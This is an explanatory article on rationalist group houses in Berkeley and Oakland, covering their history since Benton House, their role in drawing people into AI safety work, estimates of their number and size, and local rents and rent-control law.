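# Rationalist group houses in Berkeley and Oakland

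## What a rationalist group house is

A rationalist group house is a house or flat shared by three or more unrelated adults, most of them from the rationalist community, a social movement that grew out of the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Members of the movement want to reason better, and many worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Residents have private bedrooms and share the kitchen, living room and other common rooms. Since about 2010 rationalists have started such houses around the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly in Berkeley and north Oakland, two adjoining cities on the eastern side of the bay. The residents usually rent from a private landlord. Some work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and their housemates may include colleagues or the person who first suggested the job.

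Katja Grace, an AI researcher, explained in 2017 how these houses differ from ordinary group houses. About two years earlier she had invited people she especially wanted to live with to start a new house in Berkeley, which became The Bailey. In her account, a rationalist group house is a group house whose members come from a single social scene. She expected people from that scene to be interesting, and weird in ways that suited her. Her experience of group houses before she moved to the Bay Area had been mixed. At The Bailey she always found someone to talk to about gossip, AI or that week's plan for improving the world, and busy people would often stop and eat together. The house had many whiteboards and an internal currency that she found confusing. Grace was looking for neighbours when she wrote this, so her praise needs some discounting. Her definition is still the most useful one, because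 it covers how residents are chosen and leaves open what they do once they live there.

A LessWrong commenter who knew the Berkeley and Oakland houses said they usually had three to five rationalists in their twenties or early thirties, each with a private bedroom or one shared only with a romantic partner. By Grace's test, a rationalist who rents a room among strangers does not live in a rationalist group house.

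It is still often unclear whether a house counts as rationalist, mostly because the rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The two share people, money and concern about AI. An undated LessWrong notice, *berkeley group house spots open*, offered places in a house of effective altruists for up to eight months. *Rooms Available in Downtown Berkeley Group House* (Panickssery, 2023) advertised a six-bedroom house whose residents included effective altruists working at the AI company OpenAI and at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Whether either house counts as rationalist depends on who lived there that year, and it is rarely possible to tell from an advertisement.

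### Why people moved to Berkeley

The oldest of the organisations behind the move is the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to build artificial intelligence. By 2003 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had realised that getting a smarter-than-human system to share human values would be a problem in its own right, according to the student newspaper M-A Chronicle, which drew on the institute's website. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, and it is a central part of AI safety. The institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to *the sf bay area*, a page of the LessWrong wiki. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its offices are in Berkeley.

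Two other Berkeley nonprofits are the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Lightcone Infrastructure. CFAR ran workshops that taught reasoning techniques, often to people who had travelled from elsewhere. Lightcone grew from the team behind LessWrong, according to its *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, and runs the website and an event campus. Effective altruist organisations also came to the wider region. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was in the Bay Area from 2016 until it left for Britain in 2019.

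CFAR's workshops seem to have contributed directly to the migration. The wiki page cites CFAR's own 2017 impact report, which found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a participant's "expected impact" had increased. This is decent evidence that participants were moving and that CFAR kept track of it, but weak evidence that moving did anyone good, since the people most committed to this kind of work also had the most reason to move.

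Jobs explain only part of the choice of city. Many rationalists lived in Berkeley even though the large AI companies are mostly across the bay, in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. *PSA*, a post by a former San Francisco resident written after the pandemic had made remote work common, explains why. The train between San Francisco and Berkeley took about 45 minutes, long enough to keep people away from events. A surprising share of the community worked at nonprofits in the East Bay, which includes Berkeley and Oakland. Others put up with terrible commutes because they wanted to live among friends. San Francisco therefore lost rationalists to Berkeley, as more distant cities did, and perhaps faster because the move was easier.

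A commenter on that post, who had lived in all three cities, called a group house the best way to join the community and added that newcomers might have to live in one anyway for financial reasons. Even downtown Oakland had been too far from friends' houses to walk. After moving to San Francisco and out of group housing, the commenter stopped meeting new arrivals in daily life. Another San Francisco resident disagreed with the post's premise, saying the city had enough rationalists and effective altruists for a community, along with the staff of the AI companies. Neither disputed that the committed core was in Berkeley and Oakland.

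Newer workplaces have also drawn people to the area. More than 40 people, including researchers, were working at FAR.Labs, an AI safety co-working space in downtown Berkeley, when its parent organisation posted the job advertisement *Co-working Space Manager*. In 2022 local EA organisers reported that most senior or heavily involved members in Berkeley worked on AI safety, so a newcomer to the field could find employers, desks and spare rooms within a short walk of one another.

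### The houses from 2009 to 2026

In 2009 people associated with the Singularity Institute were sharing a house in Santa Clara, at the southern end of the bay. Shared houses began to appear in Berkeley in late 2010. The Bailey opened in about 2015, and by 2017 four rationalist houses were close together on Ward Street in Berkeley, where Grace and others hoped to create a whole neighbourhood.

The pandemic interrupted this. The wiki page on the Bay Area opens with a warning that Covid-19 led many people to move and that its description may be out of date. By the summer of 2022 many visitors were arriving again, many of them for AI safety programmes, and at least one large EA house in Berkeley had no guest space for weeks.

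In 2023 Lightcone opened its event campus, Lighthaven, which gave the community a large venue that was not also a home. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025) called it the movement's de facto headquarters, and it was still hosting events when *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) described an evening there. Group houses continued to operate after the campus opened. In 2025 a volunteer was collecting room requests through an online form and forwarding them to the managers of Berkeley group houses, and houses were still advertising rooms in 2026.

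### Older and parallel forms of shared living

Berkeley had shared houses long before it had rationalists. *Communal Living Sketches in Berkeley* (Jaramillo, 2015) traces the Berkeley Student Cooperative to 14 students who wanted cheaper rent and food in 1933. By 2015 it had more than 1,300 members in 20 properties, or about 65 people per property, far larger than anything the rationalists have built. The communes of the late 1960s shared more than housing. The One World Family, whose members believed in extraterrestrial beings and followed a "spiritual master", came to Berkeley in 1969 with a core of about 35 adults and 11 children. They kept a common bank account and decided everything by consensus. Rationalist housemates keep their own incomes and split the rent. Like the commune, they don't own their homes. The One World Family never had the capital to buy property, and the student cooperative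 bought the houses the commune had been living in in 1975. Jai Jai Noire, a member of a small Berkeley housing cooperative, told Jaramillo that everyone in a true cooperative owns a share, a standard that a rented rationalist house does not meet. Grace's ideal was closer to cohousing, in which households have private homes and share meals and facilities. Berkeley already had a cohousing community of 15 units and about 30 residents.

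Rationalist group houses closely resemble San Francisco's technology houses, and outsiders easily confuse the two. *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (Ruiz and You, July 2024) describes a scene with some 50 houses in a shared spreadsheet, from twenty-person cooperatives with chore schedules to "hacker houses" for people starting companies. One of these, HF0, gives founders three-month residencies and takes over their daily chores so they can work. Some founder houses supply laboratory space or computing power for training AI models. Many of the domestic arrangements would be familiar in Berkeley, including bulk groceries, house meetings, heavy use of office software, and a trial stay before the residents vote on a newcomer. But founder houses select for business ambition and often have an operator who runs a programme, whereas rationalist housemates mostly choose one another from an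 existing circle of readers, friends and colleagues. Not every group house in the East Bay is rationalist. Radish, a six-building compound in Oakland, belongs to the broader co-living scene that Ruiz and You describe. *AI Community Linked to Disturbing Culture of Sexual Assault* (Landymore, 2026) reports allegations of harassment and rape at prominent AI hacker houses, but these should not be counted as evidence about rationalist homes in Berkeley merely because both have links to AI.

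### How many there are, and how large

Nobody has published a count of the houses, but their size is easier to establish. The commenter's figure of three to five residents is at the low end; EA organisers in Berkeley gave a range of three to nine in 2022, covering both group houses and flats. The four houses that Grace and her neighbours were trying to fill in 2017 had between three and eight bedrooms, and Panickssery's had six. A typical house probably has about five or six residents, though couples sharing a room raise the number and empty rooms lower it.

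The total number of houses can only be estimated roughly. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, put the Bay Area scene at a few hundred people in 2017 and wrote that "a lot" of them lived in group houses. If there were 300 people, and between a quarter and half of them lived in houses of five, there would have been 15 to 30 houses. Those shares are guesses, and the scene has changed a good deal since. *Rationalist community*, a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article, describes "many" Bay Area rationalists as living in intentional communities (groups that live together by design) but gives no figure.

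A voluntary online survey of LessWrong's readers has run in most years since 2009 and includes a question about whom they live with. In the *2022 survey results*, 39 people, or 21.9% of those who answered, lived with roommates. The share was 17.5% in 2023 and 19.0% in 2024. These figures don't show what share of rationalists live in group houses. The survey covers readers all over the world, and only about half of them were in the United States in the two later rounds. Their roommates may also have no connection to LessWrong. And because respondents pick a single answer, someone who shares a Berkeley house with a spouse and four friends may choose "partner" and not be counted as living with roommates.

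The samples are also small, with 186 people taking the survey in 2022 and 279 in 2024, compared with 3,083 in 2016. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) describes its own demographic questions as the best available view of who is in the community. That is probably true, which suggests that the other sources are even weaker.

Those alternatives are mostly posts, comments and advertisements by people who had a reason to write. A house appears online when it has a room to fill, so one with high turnover may leave a dozen notices, while one where the same five friends live for eight years may leave none. Even the undated sign-up form *Bay Area Rationalist Housing* collected rooms offered and rooms wanted, so contented residents of a full house had no reason to use it. Longer descriptions tend to come from proud founders or from former residents with a grievance, and journalists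 look for unusual houses. These accounts can be accurate, but a reader who relies on them will overestimate how common drama and vacancies are and learn little about ordinary weeks.

People inside the community have the same trouble. In the discussion where the commenter described houses of three to five, another Bay Area rationalist, who knew many others locally, had never come across group living and was baffled that anyone thought it normal among rationalists. The first commenter replied that a large part of their circle lived that way. A third participant knew of just two rationalists in shared housing, both with ordinary roommates. Each was generalising from a circle of friends, and people who live in group houses tend to know others who do.

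## How houses drew people into AI safety work

The Singularity Institute used its shared house in Santa Clara to recruit. Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community who interviewed former residents, calls it Benton House in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) and describes it as the first rationalist group house, meant to bring in talented young rationalists. It was unusual because a nonprofit chose the residents and paid for their food and beds, whereas friends splitting the rent have run most of the later houses in Berkeley and Oakland. But the organisers were open about what they wanted from the house, and several residents wrote about their time in it.

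### Benton House and the Visiting Fellows programme

Fifteen LessWrong readers gathered in the house in the summer of 2009. That December the Singularity Institute (SIAI) began taking new visitors all year round. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) described a big house with whiteboards and projects for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Newcomers would join the projects, learn, and "consider long term life paths", so a change of career was part of the offer from the start. By May 2010, according to the institute's post *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, stays ran from a week to three months and the institute covered flights, room and board.

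Applying took one email, with a CV and a few sentences of explanation. Salamon thought that capable people were holding back because they feared they weren't good enough, and asked them to apply anyway and let the institute decide. When an eighteen-year-old who had left school asked online which skills would be useful, Salamon asked for an email, saying that people choose better paths when they talk them over with others. LessWrong readers also encouraged applicants. Under the May 2010 call, people who simply reported sending an email got enough upvotes that another commenter remarked on it. One resident praised a housemate's cauliflower soup and asked any applicant who came for the food to mention it, because residents got referral rewards, though this may have been a joke.

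One fellow, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of holiday there in 2009, working on the website for the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and on an online tool that took a user's probabilities for various events and calculated what followed from them. Another stayed a month, helped someone learn to program in C, worked on a grant application, proofread other people's writing and drafted a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once people try to use it for control. By February 2011 the fellows were trying to model "friendliness", the institute's word for the property that would make a powerful AI safe for people, and were also working on decision theory and the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien life.

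Nobody assigned most of this work, and some fellows found that hard. Kaj Sotala wrote in *Travel diary, days 38-47* (2010) that residents were basically free to do whatever they wanted. This bothered him at first, but he grew to prefer it. The house had just begun to use a points system. According to Mike Blume, a long-term fellow who liked the idea but had not used the system himself, fellows still picked their own projects, and the points gave them a rough guide to which would be most valuable. They could presumably use the points to compare a LessWrong post with a share in a research paper. Neither Blume nor Sotala explained who set the values or whether the points could buy anything.

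The programme was a poor way to get papers written. One of the institute's researchers later admitted that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to make progress on its planned papers through visiting fellows. Versions of many of these papers appeared after long delays.

The programme may have done better as a way of meeting people. Karnofsky (2011), in notes for the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded a conversation with Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, and others at the institute. They described it as mostly a way to bring interesting people in for a few months, and said it had almost paid for itself in donations. It cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the institute's total spending of roughly $500,000 a year. Three people, including Murray, received $1,500 a month plus room and board, and the rest received only room and board. These figures were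 estimates given in conversation, and the claim about donations came from people with an interest in defending the programme. *SIAI*, a 2011 review of the institute's finances, gives that claim a little outside support. It was written by someone who had never donated to the institute and began to consider doing so after reading about the fellows.

In late 2010 the institute gave up the Santa Clara house and began moving the programme to a larger, permanent home in Berkeley. In January 2011 it was still using temporary arrangements, and Murray told Karnofsky that the programme in its existing form would end in March. A summer course called Rationality Boot Camp was planned for June. The Visiting Fellows therefore spent only a few months in Berkeley, where most of the later houses opened.

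### Mike Blume's route from reader to donor

Two accounts of Blume's path exist. Sotala interviewed him in the house in 2010, and Blume looked back on that path for Brennan in 2025.

Blume found Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias after a roommate recommended the web comic XKCD. The comic mentioned Reddit, where users were sharing links to the essays. Blume still considered himself a Christian, and he found the essays on self-deception very uncomfortable. He decided that he already knew the right answer about God and had been avoiding it. When Yudkowsky started LessWrong, Blume posted there and became one of its more highly rated authors.

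Blume was then a PhD student in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara. Salamon was passing through and proposed a LessWrong meetup, and the next day she talked with him about existential risk. She argued that with billions of lives at stake, a person with one chance in a thousand of changing the outcome did as much good as someone sure to save millions. This is an expected value calculation, in which seven billion lives multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them equals seven million. The argument depends on that probability, which is a very high estimate of one physics student's influence on the world's fate. The institute's staff did not want to rest their case on tiny probabilities, and they agreed with Karnofsky when he said in 2011 that an infinitesimal chance of success could not justify a project, however large the potential benefit.

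Blume asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara for the summer of 2009. A year later he still lived there and was no longer really a PhD student.

Blume first tried research, helping two others with an economics paper, and concluded that people like his co-author were much more productive at it. He liked computers, so he took on the household's technical support. He set up an internal copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss projects, and a private network so that people elsewhere could connect. At first only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so Blume got his licence at 24. He found the shopping trips daunting but enjoyed cooking for ten people. By the time of the interview he was handing over the system administration and interning for a startup that collected favourable and hostile reviews of popular science books. The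 startup was just Blume and its founder, working on laptops in the sunroom. Blume wanted the experience so that he could find a steady programming job, which he thought would pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns.

In 2025 he gave a less polished account of the same period, saying he had arrived at the end of "a super depressive and dysfunctional phase". Brennan adds that he had been lonely and unemployed. On tired mornings he told himself that the whole future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now thinks nobody can keep that up forever without burning out. But he got his first programming job while he was part of the house. He still works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan calls a common rationalist career.

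The two accounts fit together, though neither is neutral. When another fellow interviewed Blume in 2010, Blume was living in the house, and some of the diary's readers were possible applicants. One reader commented that the interview made life in the house easier to picture and that this created enthusiasm. Brennan uses Blume as a happy contrast to people harmed by other groups.

In Santa Barbara, before Blume moved in, Salamon made the case for working on existential risk. The house gave him somewhere to live while he found out that he was not a researcher, and the jobs he did there grew into a trade. Michael Vassar, then a senior figure at the institute, had compared the house to a university, and Blume agreed. Blume thought Yudkowsky hoped to delegate the problem of human survival to a machine smarter than people, while the fellows' house was meant to help delegate it to a large, connected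 group of capable people who would come up with new ideas.

### Talk, spare rooms, introductions and parties

The clearest account of a housemate changing someone's mind comes from New York. In *The EA case for an EA Group House*, Jen Baik (2026) describes The Celery, a house she started there. One resident worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and over about a year he occasionally talked about his work in the kitchen. When *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid and dangerous progress in AI, came out, he regularly urged her to read it. She badgered him with beginner's questions and became convinced that AI safety mattered. A public lecture could hardly have had the same effect, because he was still there the next day to answer her. How far this changed her work is less clear. In a comment on organising effective altruists in San Francisco, Baik wished for a co-organiser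 who would take over the AI safety workshops and leave her the more sociable events.

Visitors get a concentrated version of the same thing. In 2012 Shannon Friedman, a counsellor living in Berkeley, offered her spare room on LessWrong to women in the community. In *Berkeley visit report*, an organiser of a LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado, describes taking up the offer and coming for four days with a friend. Friedman planned the stay around her wish to get to know people at the Singularity Institute and CFAR. A mathematician who also had a room in the house moved out of it so that she could sleep there. She met Julia Galef of CFAR, and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, who discussed her friend's work in finance. She went home with new friends and a writing partner. She wrote the report too soon after the trip for it to show whether the visit led to a job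 in AI safety.

Someone who spent two weeks with the institute's fellows during the Benton House period reported changing some beliefs about AI after talking to people there. The guest had also written a LessWrong post in a place where everyone treated that as time well spent, and now felt "in the network". They still planned to succeed in a field they enjoyed and donate some of the money to reducing existential risk. Members later tried to make such visits easier to arrange. *Projects-in-Progress Thread* includes an appeal for entries to *Mi Casa Lesswrong*, a wiki list of houses around the world that would take in visiting rationalists. Baik's house hosted more than ten travellers, and she found that she kept in touch more steadily with guests than with people she had met once at an event.

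Introductions to employers are hard to document. Blume, for example, worked in the house with the founder he interned for, who was also helping him look for a permanent job. A housemate of Baik's was taking part in an accelerator, a programme that supports new startups, and introduced her to the people running it. She then helped them and their startups without pay during a career break. Neither job was in AI safety. A newcomer to the Berkeley house that advertised residents from OpenAI and CHAI in 2023 could have asked people better placed to help with AI safety jobs, but the advertisement is not evidence that anyone got an introduction.

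Free lodging was the most expensive thing a house could offer, and Benton House is the strongest example. Blume could try research, drop it and learn to program without paying rent. The offer favoured students, the unemployed and people with generous holidays. One reader of the December 2009 call pointed out that a month without salary would be hard to manage, even with board and airfare paid. Ordinary group houses can lower a newcomer's costs, but someone still has to pay the rent. One of Brennan's interviewees thought the early community had been more willing to support people who were struggling, and that once those people were doing better they "pulled the ladder up behind them". Brennan was not sure, having seen the present community support a lot of people and fail a lot of others.

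Parties reach people who don't live in a group house. In September 2010 the fellows held a LessWrong meetup at Benton House for Yudkowsky's birthday and invited readers to meet him over good food. Meeting him was a considerable draw because, by Brennan's account, he kept his distance from community-building, including Benton House, although Sotala's diary says he visited that spring to ask residents to watch him write, because he worked faster with an audience. The visitor from Colorado also met him at a housewarming party in San Francisco in 2012, along with a physicist from SpaceX, a startup founder and a man trying to combine martial arts with rationality training.

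The reputation of these parties now brings people from across the country. In 2026 a New Yorker who had already settled on AI safety wrote in *InkSF an opening on finding the highest impact in AI safety* that to understand the people building AI and the people trying to make it safe, they would need to go to "their parties" and absorb as much as possible. The writer was flying to San Francisco the next day and wanted a room in a communal house in Berkeley from the middle of May. Scott Alexander's comic story *Even More Bay Area House Party* includes an "AI Circle" that meets in a side nook at every party and never changes. As fiction, it suggests only that regular guests would recognise the type. Parties also don't help newcomers who don't hear about them or can't get an invitation.

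### Who moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR

The only sizeable numbers on this kind of recruitment come from CFAR, a workshop provider, and they concern moving to the region. CFAR (2017) surveyed its former participants in May 2016 and again, with an updated form, in June 2017 to find out how many were doing more good because of CFAR. Staff read the answers and put a person in the "increase in expected impact" group if they judged that the person was now on a high-impact path, that this path was substantially better than the old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Donors could qualify by giving $5,000 to effective charities or planning to give 5% of their income. Of 894 former participants, 159 qualified.

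In that group, 29% (about 46 people) reported that they had moved to the Bay Area due to CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. CFAR did not give the size of the comparison group, but roughly half of all participants answered the survey, which would put it at something like 290 people, about 20 of whom moved due to CFAR. Together, these sixty-odd people would be a noticeable addition to a scene that Alexander put at a few hundred in the same year.

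The gap between 29% and 7% is hard to interpret. CFAR acknowledged that the keenest participants may simply have been the most likely to move. The way the groups were defined would also produce some gap even if living in the Bay Area had no effect. People entered the favoured group only if staff judged that CFAR had significantly changed their path, and someone who credits CFAR with changing their career will often credit it with the move that came with the new job. The comparison is also less reliable because CFAR put about a quarter of respondents in the "no increase" category simply for lack of information.

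CFAR published no figures on where the movers lived, so its survey results don't distinguish a participant who rented a studio alone from one who took a room with five rationalists. The survey supports the claim that workshops helped bring people to the region, where some of them would have needed rooms, but it can't show that living in a group house then led anyone into AI safety.

### Whether the houses made the difference

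In 2017, CFAR staff drew on follow-up interviews to profile 22 former participants whose work seemed especially valuable. Twelve worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about the topic before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. If workshops designed to change how people think mostly reached people who were already interested in AI safety, the group houses probably did too.

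The stories from the houses fit this pattern. The fellows were LessWrong readers who had volunteered to spend weeks on existential risk. The visitor from Colorado already ran a LessWrong group, and the New Yorker of 2026 had chosen AI safety before looking for a room. Baik is the best candidate for a real conversion, but she had been an effective altruist since her time in Chicago, where the local group was her only community in a new city. She would probably have heard the argument about AI eventually, but her housemate may have led her to hear it sooner and may have been the reason she believed it.

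People for whom it didn't work are mostly missing from the record. A fellow who spent three weeks in Santa Clara, got bored and went back to their old job had little reason to write about it. Brennan writes that many people who believe AI threatens humanity lack the skills to work on the problem, and that even the luckier ones may collect rejections or drift between small grants and badly run nonprofits. CFAR's figures include a milder version of this. Its successes included 28 people who, as of 2017, had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but had neither a job in the field nor a record of relevant work. Some of them surely got there later.

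Housemates also talk about AI safety less than readers might assume. Baik says that effective altruism seldom came up in her houses, where about half the residents were effective altruists. A commenter on her post, who lived in an all-rationalist house, said such topics came up "relatively rarely" there too. The commenter expected them to come up more often around housemates new to the subject, who ask about others' work and need the background explained.

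This is one person's impression of effective altruism in general, but it fits what happened in New York. Baik's housemate talked about his work only occasionally, but within a year he had persuaded Baik, who hadn't shared his concern at first. In a house where everyone already worries about AI, hardly anyone is left to persuade. If the commenter is right, mixed houses may be better at changing minds, while the more uniform houses in Berkeley mainly help the already convinced find work, or keep at it when it goes badly.

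Blume's case shows that this second kind of help can matter a great deal. He arrived convinced but without a useful skill, and he left able to earn a living and donate some of his income. It is impossible to know from his story alone whether he would have managed that in a rented room in Santa Barbara. The institute once had emails from people who applied to be fellows, which could have supported a better test. It presumably accepted some and rejected others, and comparing their careers ten years later would have provided better evidence than memoirs, but nobody seems to have done so.

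## Rent, leases and the law that shaped them

Scott Alexander said in 2017 that so many Bay Area rationalists lived in group houses because rent was high. How much residents saved by sharing, and for how long, depended on the type of building and on who stayed in it.

### What sharing saved

Alexander and Katja Grace were then advertising houses on and near Ward Street. A five-bedroom house cost about $5,500 a month ($1,100 per bedroom), a four-bedroom about $4,200 ($1,050), and a three-bedroom a few blocks away about $3,100 (roughly $1,033).

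In *Market Medians*, a report for Berkeley's rent board, Bursell and Fabish (2020) put the median rent for one-bedroom flats newly let in 2017 at $2,027, and at $2,150 for those let between April and June. Someone who chose a Ward Street room over a one-bedroom flat at the annual median saved $930 to $990 a month, or $11,000 to $12,000 a year. Many people in their twenties would have looked at a studio instead. The median studio cost $1,750, so the saving over a studio was $650 to $720 a month.

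Tenants saved money partly because the houses were cheap. The median three-bedroom home let in 2017 cost $3,900, or $1,300 a bedroom, and the one near Ward Street rented for about a fifth less. Each of its tenants saved about $990 compared with renting a one-bedroom flat, about $730 from sharing and the rest from the low rent. Alexander conceded that the houses were old and not especially well maintained.

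Official figures for 2025 come from Williams and Eberhart (2026), in *Market Medians*, a later report in the same series.

| Home in Berkeley | Monthly rent | Rent per bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Ward Street area, three bedrooms, 2017 | about $3,100 | about $1,033 |
| Ward Street area, four bedrooms, 2017 | about $4,200 | about $1,050 |
| Ward Street area, five bedrooms, 2017 | about $5,500 | about $1,100 |
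| Median one-bedroom, 2017 | $2,027 | $2,027 |
| Median three-bedroom, 2017 | $3,900 | $1,300 |
| Median studio, 2025 | $1,895 | n/a |
| Median one-bedroom, 2025 | $2,280 | $2,280 |
| Median three-bedroom, 2025 | $4,095 | $1,365 |
| Median four-bedroom, 2025 | $5,678 | $1,420 |
| Median five-bedroom, 2025 | $6,998 | $1,400 |

Sharing a typical three-bedroom home saved $915 a month over a one-bedroom flat in 2025, compared with $727 in 2017. Larger homes saved nothing more. A room in the median five-bedroom house cost slightly more than one in the median three-bedroom, though this comparison is rough because only 21 five-bedroom tenancies began that year. People who chose the larger houses presumably did so for the company. The listings site Zumper gives a similar price for a Berkeley room, an average of $1,425 in mid-2026.

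Oakland seems to be a little cheaper. RentHop's *Average Rent in Berkeley, CA*, which also covers nearby cities, puts an Oakland one-bedroom at $2,200 and a two-bedroom at $2,500, or $1,250 a bedroom. These are advertised rents, so they don't compare exactly with the rents Berkeley landlords have registered with the city.

The median rent for a one-bedroom in Berkeley rose by only about 12% between 2017 and 2025. By 2025, rents had fallen back to near their 2018 level (The Real Deal, *Berkeley rents plunge to near 2018 levels*, 2025). Local landlords blamed the fall on the growing supply of housing. Leah Simon-Weisberg, a former chair of the rent board, thought rents had reached the most people could pay.

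Rents may no longer be stable. Williams and Eberhart give a median one-bedroom rent of $2,650 for the last three months of 2025, well above the median for the whole year. The season doesn't explain the jump, because in each year from 2016 to 2019 the last quarter was cheaper than the year as a whole. A data error might explain it. On its *Data & Reports* page, the Berkeley Rent Board warns that staff have found possible discrepancies in the 2025 data and are checking them.

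### How Zendo's founders got their house

Only 91 of the 3,991 new tenancies that Berkeley landlords registered in 2025 were for homes with four or more bedrooms. Bursell and Fabish counted 105 new three-bedroom tenancies between April and June 2017 but only five between October and December, so a group that loses its house in the autumn may have almost nothing to choose from.

Shannon Friedman, the counsellor who lent her spare room to LessWrong visitors in 2012, described in *Tips for Starting Group Houses* how her group got a Berkeley house called Zendo. She had set up alerts on PadMapper, a site that gathers rental listings, and happened to be reading email when one arrived. She called within an hour and arranged to see the property manager straight away. While she was there, another applicant offered the manager a down payment. Friedman handed over completed applications and credit reports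 for the whole group, and she was fairly certain that this and her speed were why they beat several rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of three people she thanked for help with the search.

Preparation matters more for a group than for a couple. A landlord letting to five strangers has five credit histories to consider, and any one of the five can delay the application by being slow with a form. Friedman advised collecting everything before starting the search, because good places sometimes went within a day.

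Zendo cost $200 to $300 less per room than similar places nearby listed during the same search. In a five-bedroom house, that would save the household $1,000 to $1,500 a month. Friedman credited her methods with getting the house, which seems right, but the manager had presumably set the low rent before she called. Her speed let the group take a bargain that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Her account also describes only a successful search, and groups that prepared just as carefully but lost out haven't written guides.

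Friedman found that most would-be groups failed early because their members never noticed that they wanted different things. If one person wants a pretty house and another a cheap one, each blocks the other's choices and the group never agrees. Zendo's residents had agreed in advance on some large expenses, including a cleaner and a hot tub. The hot tub cost quite a bit more than Friedman had estimated, so she asked the others the most they were willing to spend and stayed under that limit. For projects that some people wanted more than others, she suggested letting each person contribute what the project was worth to them and seeing whether the total covered the cost.

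People also find houses through luck and ordinary websites. The volunteer behind *How to Get Housing in Berkeley*, who passes room requests to group house managers, found an eight-bedroom house through a general listings service that the guide describes as a little sketchier than the others.

Friedman blamed rent control for making good places in Berkeley so hard to find. Tenants with old, low rents have good reason to stay. For four-bedroom homes whose tenants moved in between 1999 and 2005, the median rent limit is $2,366, 58% below the price of a new tenancy. But rent control can't explain the whole shortage, because the law doesn't cover most detached houses.

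### Which houses have limited rents

Berkeley voters adopted the city's rent ordinance in 1980. It now limits the rent on more than 20,000 of about 29,000 rental homes, according to the Berkeley Rent Board's *Rent Control 101*. Landlords choose the rent at the start of a tenancy, but after that they can raise it only by an annual adjustment tied to inflation. Since 2024 the adjustment has been capped at 5%, according to the board's *Measure BB Changes to Berkeley's Rent Ordinance*. Landlords who skipped earlier increases may still add them.

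Oakland is stricter, limiting annual rent increases to 60% of inflation or 3%, whichever is lower. The limit for the year from August 2026 is 2.3%, according to the City of Oakland's *Learn More About Allowable Rent Increases*. Owners can also catch up on increases they skipped in the past five years, but no annual increase may currently exceed 6.9%, three times the current rate.

The Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act, which California's legislature passed in 1995, limits rent control in both cities. According to the City of Berkeley's *Rent Stabilization Ordinance*, the act stops cities from controlling the starting rent of a new tenancy, or any rent for single-family homes and newer buildings. Landlords can therefore charge market rent once a rent-limited tenancy ends, a right known as the vacancy reset.

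The exemption for single-family homes probably matters more to rationalist group houses. The Berkeley Rent Board's *Is Your Unit Covered by Rent Control?* lists most multi-unit properties built before June 1980 as fully covered. A single-family home whose tenancy began in 1996 or later is only partially covered. The landlord needs a reason listed in the ordinance, such as unpaid rent, to evict the tenants, but the city doesn't limit the rent. So if the Ward Street houses were legally single-family homes, a group that signed one lease for a whole house in 2017 had no rent ceiling. Oakland covers most multifamily properties built before 1983 but not single-family homes or condominiums, according to the City of Oakland's *Rent Registration*.

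California added a weaker statewide limit with the Tenant Protection Act of 2019. The Berkeley Rent Board's *AB 1482*, a guide to that act, gives the limit as 5% plus inflation or 10%, whichever is lower. In Berkeley, the limit is 8.8% from August 2026. At that rate, the rent on a $5,500-a-month house could rise by at most $484 a month, or about $97 for each of five residents. Homes less than 15 years old are exempt, and the act expires at the start of 2030.

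A single-family home can also be exempt from this limit, but only if the owner is not a corporation, a real estate trust or a company with a corporate member, and has told the tenants in writing that the home is exempt. For tenancies that began or were renewed from July 2020 onwards, the notice has to be in the rental agreement. A landlord who leaves it out loses the exemption. A house with a second dwelling on the same lot, which could include a garden cottage, doesn't qualify. Group house residents may want to check their lease for the notice before disputing a rent increase.

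Where the exemption does apply, protection against eviction may be worth little, because a landlord can raise the rent until the tenants leave. ABC7 News' *SF landlord skirts rent control laws* (2026) reports on a San Francisco family who moved out after their new landlord nearly doubled the rent under the exemption for single-family homes and condominiums. The law worked the same way for tenants of exempt houses in Berkeley, though the market there had been much flatter.

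### One lease or several

An exempt house can come back under rent control if its residents rent their rooms separately. Jonathan Owens rented bedrooms in his Oakland home to three unrelated people and argued that the rooms were exempt because the house was. In *Owens v. City of Oakland*, a state appeal court disagreed and held that the city's ordinance covered each room rented to a separate tenant. Shortly after the ruling, Leaderman (2020) treated it on a law firm's property blog as an extension of rent control and another worry for homeowners during the pandemic. According to the City of Oakland's *Single-Family-Home Exemption Certificates* (2022), the city no longer certifies single-family homes as permanently exempt, although most are still exempt.

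If a landlord in Berkeley rents out five or more rooms in a single-family home on separate leases, the city treats each room as a home with its own rent limit. A five-bedroom group house could therefore have five rent limits if each room has its own lease, but no local limit if the tenants share one lease.

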